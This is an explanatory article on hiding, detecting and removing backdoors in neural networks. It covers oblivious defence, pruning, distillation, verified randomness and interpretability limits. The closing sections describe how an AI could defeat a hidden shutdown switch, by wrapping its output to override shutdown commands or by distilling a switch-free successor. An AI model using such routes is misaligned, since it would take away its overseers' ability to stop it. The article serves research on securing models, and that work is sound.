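Ahmed tested only the reading, and with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude received all the weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 numbers each, and could not run code or the networks. It was good at local calculations, and correctly worked out, for example, that training had stopped after about three steps in some networks. But Ahmed found no sign that it followed the computation from input to output.

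Claude often seemed to guess familiar examples when it lacked evidence. It correctly named CIFAR-10 as the source of two networks' training pictures, but gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. When Ahmed rearranged the output categories of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found which outputs belonged together but misidentified every pair it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the dataset's usual order.

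These were mostly single runs, and Ahmed does not claim to refute the report on GPT-6 Astra. Still, this kind of error would be serious in a search for backdoors. A searcher wants to know how a network differs from others of its kind, and an AI that assumes the network is typical may miss the difference.

Reliable editing of weights would help the hider. Kaneko's theorem covers only functions that enter a network through the labels of its training examples, so it would not apply to a function that an AI wrote directly into the weights. Ahmed notes that a successful edit may come from trial and error rather than understanding, but a hider could use the edit without understanding why it works.

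In Aaronson's off-switch scenario, the searcher might also be an AI. He told Filan that such an AI could avoid the switch by training a second AI to replace it. It would then have its own alignment problem, because it would have to make sure its replacement shared its goals.

### Who do researchers think is favoured?

In 2023, Aaronson declined to predict a winner, and later evidence has not settled which side will win. Cryptographers have extended their proofs to some deep networks, and searchers have learned to recover many of the backdoors that training produces.

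The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda once thought that studying a model's internals was a realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He now doubts that any current approach, including behavioural testing, can provide them. His argument concerns deceptive AI systems, but it also applies to backdoors. A searcher who finds no backdoor cannot easily tell whether the model has none or she missed it, and it is unclear whether understanding 99 per cent of the model would be enough. One reply is that she could run only the part she understands. Others object that explanations so far cover much less than 99 per cent of even small parts of models.

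He still wants interpretability to be one of several defences, because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. The base-rate example supports this reasoning, since a second detector helped most when its mistakes were independent of the first's. He also makes an exception for a future in which many AI systems do interpretability research, because he does not think he can predict what they would achieve.

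Kaneko makes the strongest case for the searcher. A backdoor may respond to an unlimited number of triggers, so a defender who blocks them one at a time will never finish. Someone who recovers the rule behind the triggers can also recognise new ones, and Kaneko proved that this is possible for backdoors learned from poisoned labels if the searcher has enough labelled examples. He expects the examples to come from people who attack the model to test it, or from investigations of earlier attacks. Khilar regards the trigger-naming results as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim.

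On this view, a hider who repeatedly uses his backdoor gives the searcher the evidence she needs. This is most useful to a company that keeps logs, has already identified an attack, and has reason to think the backdoor came from poisoned data. It does not help a client who has just received a network and has never seen its trigger.

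## Can a hidden function be removed or prevented without being found?

Someone who receives a network can sometimes remove a hidden function without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a few simple kinds of task, even for backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. The proof does not extend to language models. For those, the only options are further training, which removes some backdoors but only suppresses others, and controlling how the model is made.

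A searcher who can't detect a hidden function may still be able to remove it, because removal, unlike detection, doesn't require telling altered networks from honest ones. She can treat both in the same way, as long as honest networks remain about as useful as before.

### Working out one answer from others

The proof builds on random self-reducibility, an idea theoretical computer scientists developed in the 1980s. A function has this property if anyone can work out its answer for a given input from its answers for random inputs.

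Suppose the correct rule f is to multiply a number from 0 to 100 by 7 and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. A network follows this rule except on the input 20, where the hider has made it answer 0 instead of 39. Because f is linear, every number r satisfies

f(20) = f(20 + r) − f(r)

where sums and differences also wrap around at 101. A client who wants the answer for 20 picks r at random, say 33, and asks the network about 53 and 33. It answers 68 and 29, and the difference is 39, which is correct.

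Her method fails only if r is 0 or 20, the two values that make her ask about 20 itself. These are 2 of the 101 possible values, so the chance of failure is about 2 per cent. If she tries three times with fresh values of r and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 0.1 per cent.

The client does not need to know that the trigger is 20, or even that a trigger exists. The hider cannot prepare for her questions, because each one on its own is a random number. To spoil her answers, he would have to make the network wrong on many inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect.

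### What counts as removal

Goldwasser and colleagues define backdoors very broadly. Many different networks may be accurate enough for a client, and a dishonest supplier can pick whichever one suits him. Removal means replacing that network with one he did not influence.

The removal procedure can query the suspect network and may also draw correctly labelled examples of the task. If the suspect's error rate is at most ε₀, the result must satisfy two conditions, except with negligible probability:

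- **Security:** the result is essentially the same as a network from a clean source, which depends on the task but not on the suspect network.
- **Accuracy:** its error rate is at most ε₁.

In the strictest version, "essentially the same" means that the statistical distance between the two distributions of networks is negligible. A weaker version for numerical predictions requires only that each answer be within a fixed tolerance δ of the clean one. A "global" procedure produces a new network, while a "local" one cleans a single answer at a time, which can take much less work. Either must take less work than training a new network, since the client could otherwise discard the suspect network and train another.

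The client can check the suspect's error rate herself with a modest number of examples, but she has to assume something about the task, such as that the true answers are close to a linear function. Unlike in ARC's game, the hider may choose the trigger, but he does not control the true answers.

The definition covers every sufficiently accurate network, including those with hidden functions that nobody planted. But the clean source may be honest training, and if honest training tends to produce a harmful behaviour, a procedure could meet the definition and still leave that behaviour in place.

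### Linear functions and polynomials

For real-valued inputs, such as the measurements behind a price estimate, the client cannot just add a random number, because the sum might fall outside the range in which she has tested the network. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest. They choose the points together, but each one is uniformly distributed over the allowed region. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the answers at the two points determine the answer at the input of interest. The client repeats this several times and takes the median.

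This magnifies small errors. In a ball with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If the ball has radius 1 and the input of interest is at its centre, the two random points might be 0.97 and 0.99 away. An error of 0.01 in the answer at the farther point would shift the estimate at the centre by almost 0.5.

In general, errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, n. To guarantee answers within δ, the theorem requires the network to be within δ/(20n) of the true answer on most inputs. With 100 inputs and a tolerance of $100, the supplied network would have to be accurate to 5 cents.

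Within the tolerance, the hider can still decide where the answer falls. An improved method prevents him from pushing it consistently up or down. The client compares the network's answers with some correctly labelled examples, estimates any systematic shift, and subtracts it, so the hider can influence only how much the answers vary. This requires the noise in the true labels to be harmless, meaning that no attacker controls the labels.

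The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line instead of two. Errors can now grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, and a client who only queries the network cannot avoid rapid growth if she wants to recover the exact function. For an even d, consider the polynomial

(1 − x₁² − x₂² − … − xₙ²)^(d/2)

The function equals 1 at the centre of the ball but is close to 0 almost everywhere else when n is large. A network that always output 0 would look accurate but be completely wrong at the centre.

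### Yes-or-no functions

The strongest result concerns functions of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the bits. A function is "Fourier-heavy" if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are Fourier-heavy.

The client first queries the suspect network with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method for listing the parities with large weights. The theorem requires the network to be accurate enough that its weight on each parity is within τ/3 of the true weight. A parity that should be absent from the list therefore has a weight of at most τ/3, and one that should be present has at least 2τ/3, so the hider cannot add a parity to the client's list or remove one from it.

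She then stops using the suspect network and estimates the weights from her own labelled examples. The list is the same for every accurate network, so the result contains nothing the hider chose.

The table compares the costs. The client chooses s, and a larger s makes failure less likely.

| True answers are close to | Queries to the suspect network | Labelled examples needed | Learning without the suspect network |
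|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n inputs | Proportional to s, whatever n is | None for the basic method | A number of examples at least proportional to n |
| A polynomial of degree d | Proportional to d × s | None | A number of examples that grows like n to a power proportional to d |
| A Fourier-heavy function of n bits | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | About (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)) | No polynomial-time method known for trees of depth log n |

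The standard method for learning a decision tree of depth 10 on 1,024 bits takes about 1,024¹⁰, or 10³⁰, steps. Removing a hidden function takes polynomial time, so the network is worth using even though the client does not trust it.

The theorem requires a very accurate network, though. For yes-or-no answers, the network's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². Since no weight can exceed 1, the network must be right on more than 99.3 per cent of inputs even in the easiest case. For the tree of depth 10, τ is 1/512, and the network may be wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million. The theorem would not cover the paper's opening example, in which a tax agency buys a fraud detector with 90 per cent accuracy.

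### Why the method does not reach language models

All these methods assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over the allowed region. Real text is not, since a uniformly random sequence of tokens is gibberish. We therefore can't infer how well a language model answers random prompts from its good performance on ordinary ones. Many prompts also have no single correct answer, and even when one exists, nobody knows a formula that would recover it from the answers to unrelated prompts.

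Every removal method needs assumptions about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues draw on a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which shows that if inputs can follow any distribution, a learner that can ask for the label of any input it chooses has no substantial advantage over one given random examples. Querying the suspect network would then not substantially help, and removal would be as hard as learning from scratch. It is not known whether common kinds of real-world data have enough structure to make removal easier, or whether access to the weights would help.

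Randomised smoothing makes weaker assumptions. The client adds random noise to an input several times, runs the network on each copy and combines the answers, hoping that the noise will spoil the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* finds that this defence works only if the client knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. A hider who knows what noise she will add can design a trigger that survives it. He may even force her to add so much noise that the network becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

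Every noisy copy stays close to the original input, so a hider can corrupt the network's outputs across that whole neighbourhood with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Oblivious defence avoids this weakness by spreading its queries over the entire range of inputs.

### Fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and retraining

Clients with ordinary networks have four main options, and how well each works depends on how the backdoor is built.

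Fine-tuning needs the fewest resources, but its results are inconsistent. In the Llama experiments, it removed some backdoors with little loss of ability but failed on others. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, it was reliable only when the training used the right task, which a client may not know without knowing what is hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the latent-space backdoor for image classifiers that Eggen and colleagues proposed in 2026 withstood several defences applied after training.

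The client can't remove the backdoor from the 2022 cosine network by retraining only the weights that combine the hidden neurons' outputs. The key reverses the sign of every one of those outputs, so their weighted sum changes sign whatever the new weights are. Retraining the hidden neurons' own weights too might disrupt the backdoor. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a hider could make the backdoor survive that.

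Pruning deletes parts of a network that seem to do little on ordinary inputs. It can remove a backdoor that has neurons of its own, because these may stay inactive until the trigger appears. It is much less promising when the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, since deleting them also lowers accuracy. In the cosine network, every hidden neuron carries the backdoor, so a client who deleted half of them would still have it in the other half. Deleting the parts that look suspicious may not be enough either, since Khilar's backdoor barely depended on the weights that had revealed its trigger.

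Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the suspect network's answers, is enough to remove a backdoor triggered by a valid signature. Unless one of the client's training inputs happens to carry a valid signature, the suspect network gives exactly the answers the clean classifier would have given, so she gets the same new network she would have got by distilling the clean classifier. Testing cannot find the backdoor for the same reason.

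The new network copies whatever the suspect does on the inputs the client uses. The fraud detector in the tax example might contain a secret blacklist of people whose returns it always flags. If some of their returns were among the training inputs, the new network could learn to flag them too. Distillation also loses useful behaviour that the training inputs don't bring out. This is a serious drawback for a language model, which people value partly because it can handle unusual requests.

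Retraining from trusted data discards the suspect network. It is the most thorough option and the most expensive, and it requires expertise that many clients hire a contractor to provide. The client must also draw new random numbers, because reusing the supplier's random hidden layer in a cosine network would recreate the backdoor even if the training data were clean.

The table shows how well each option should work against two of the 2022 constructions. Except for the results on gradient descent and on distilling a signature check, the entries are inferences from how the backdoors work, not experimental findings.

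| Option | Signature check | Cosine network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fails if the hider has made the network resist gradient descent | Fails if only the output weights change; otherwise unknown |
| Pruning inactive neurons | May work if the check has its own neurons | Fails, because every hidden neuron carries the backdoor |
| Distillation into a new network | Works, unless a training input carries a valid signature | Should work if the new network has fresh random weights |
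| Retraining from trusted data | Works | Works if the client draws fresh random weights |

### Controlling the random numbers

A client who supplies the data herself and checks that the contractor follows the agreed training algorithm can still receive a backdoored network. In the 2022 cosine network and the deep network of Bogdanov and colleagues, the hider tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If the client repeated the training with the contractor's random numbers, she would get the same network, backdoor included.

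*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* lists three ways to close this gap. The client can supply the random numbers, the contractor can prove that he drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly. Joint generation uses a coin-flipping protocol, a type of procedure that dates from 1981. A simple version works like this:

1. Each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope.
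2. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings.
3. They combine the strings with XOR, so 0110 and 1100 give 1010.

If at least one server is honest, its string is random and the others had to choose theirs without seeing it, so the combined string is random too. A server could still refuse to reveal its string after seeing the others, so the protocol needs a rule for that case. Publicly verifiable randomness serves the same purpose. The contractor might have to use numbers that an independent source publishes after he has committed to the network's design, and anyone could check them later.

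The client must also check that the trainer uses the agreed numbers. This is easy for the constructions with a frozen random layer, because she can compare that layer with the numbers directly. If training changes every layer, she has to repeat the training or ask for a mathematical proof that he did it correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

With honest random numbers, the hider in these constructions could not give the weights a secret relation to a key. To find a useful key afterwards, he would have to solve the same hard problem as everyone else. Honest random numbers would also prevent a trainer from planting the ownership mark that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, since the mark and the backdoor are the same thing.

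A backdoor in the training data would survive all of this. The contractor could prove that he had followed the algorithm exactly, and the network would still have learned the backdoor from the poisoned examples. Honestly generated random numbers would also not prevent harmful behaviour that arises in ordinary training, or make a cosine network safe, because outsiders can attack even one that was trained honestly.

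The 2022 paper identifies a more basic limit, which is that verified training suits only a client who knows what she wants done and needs just computing power. It leaves open the case where she is also paying for expertise. The contractor then chooses the data, the design and the training method, and she has no agreed procedure to check his work against.

### When the hider wants safety

In the off-switch scenario, the developers hide the function and the AI has a reason to search for it. Aaronson imagines a model that shuts itself down when it receives the instruction "ROSEBUD456", which the developers hide so well that the model could not find it in its own weights in any realistic amount of time. He does not claim that anyone can build this yet. The 2022 theorems cover only certain classes of model, and he says technical problems with the paper containing them call for further work.

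He raises two objections himself. The AI could run inside a wrapper, code that monitors the AI's output and overwrites anything that looks like obedience to a shutdown command. Or it could train a second AI with the same goals and no switch.

The wrapper and the second AI would both defeat the switch without finding the command. The wrapper only needs to recognise a shutdown, which is much easier than guessing what would cause one. The first AI could create the second by distillation, training it only on the first AI's own answers. If the switch were a signature check, the second AI would then not inherit it unless the training inputs included a valid command.

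Aaronson's replies are only partly reassuring. He pointed out in 2023 that the AI might hesitate to replace itself because it would face its own alignment problem with the replacement. But this would deter the AI only if it could not solve that problem, and it does not address the wrapper.

Danylo Yakymenko, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that a hidden switch is coercion rather than alignment. He thought that the switch might help to turn off a stolen model, but that an AI able to escape human control could easily disable it. Aaronson answered that emergency shutdown procedures are as desirable for AI as for nuclear reactors, and that the question is whether they remain possible as AI becomes arbitrarily capable. If they do not, he would like a theorem that explains why.

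Such a theorem would need a definition of "unremovable", and none exists yet. Aaronson suggests a relative standard, under which the AI could remove the switch only by giving up more ability than it was willing to lose. No switch can be absolutely unremovable, because anyone with enough data and computing power can train a new network without it. A definition would therefore have to compare the difficulty of removing the switch with that of training a new network, and include a way to measure lost ability. How much ability the AI is willing to lose also depends on its goals, which the developers may not know.

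Existing theorems settle only parts of the question. The 2022 proof that a network can resist gradient descent rules out only one method of removal. The results on oblivious defence count against the developers. If a network is accurate enough and its task is close to linear, polynomial or Fourier-heavy, an efficient procedure can remove every backdoor, including an off switch. For tasks with no such structure, removal through queries alone may be as hard as learning from scratch, as the developers would want. But an AI with access to its own weights might find a more efficient way, and a wrapper would stop the switch from having any effect without removing it.
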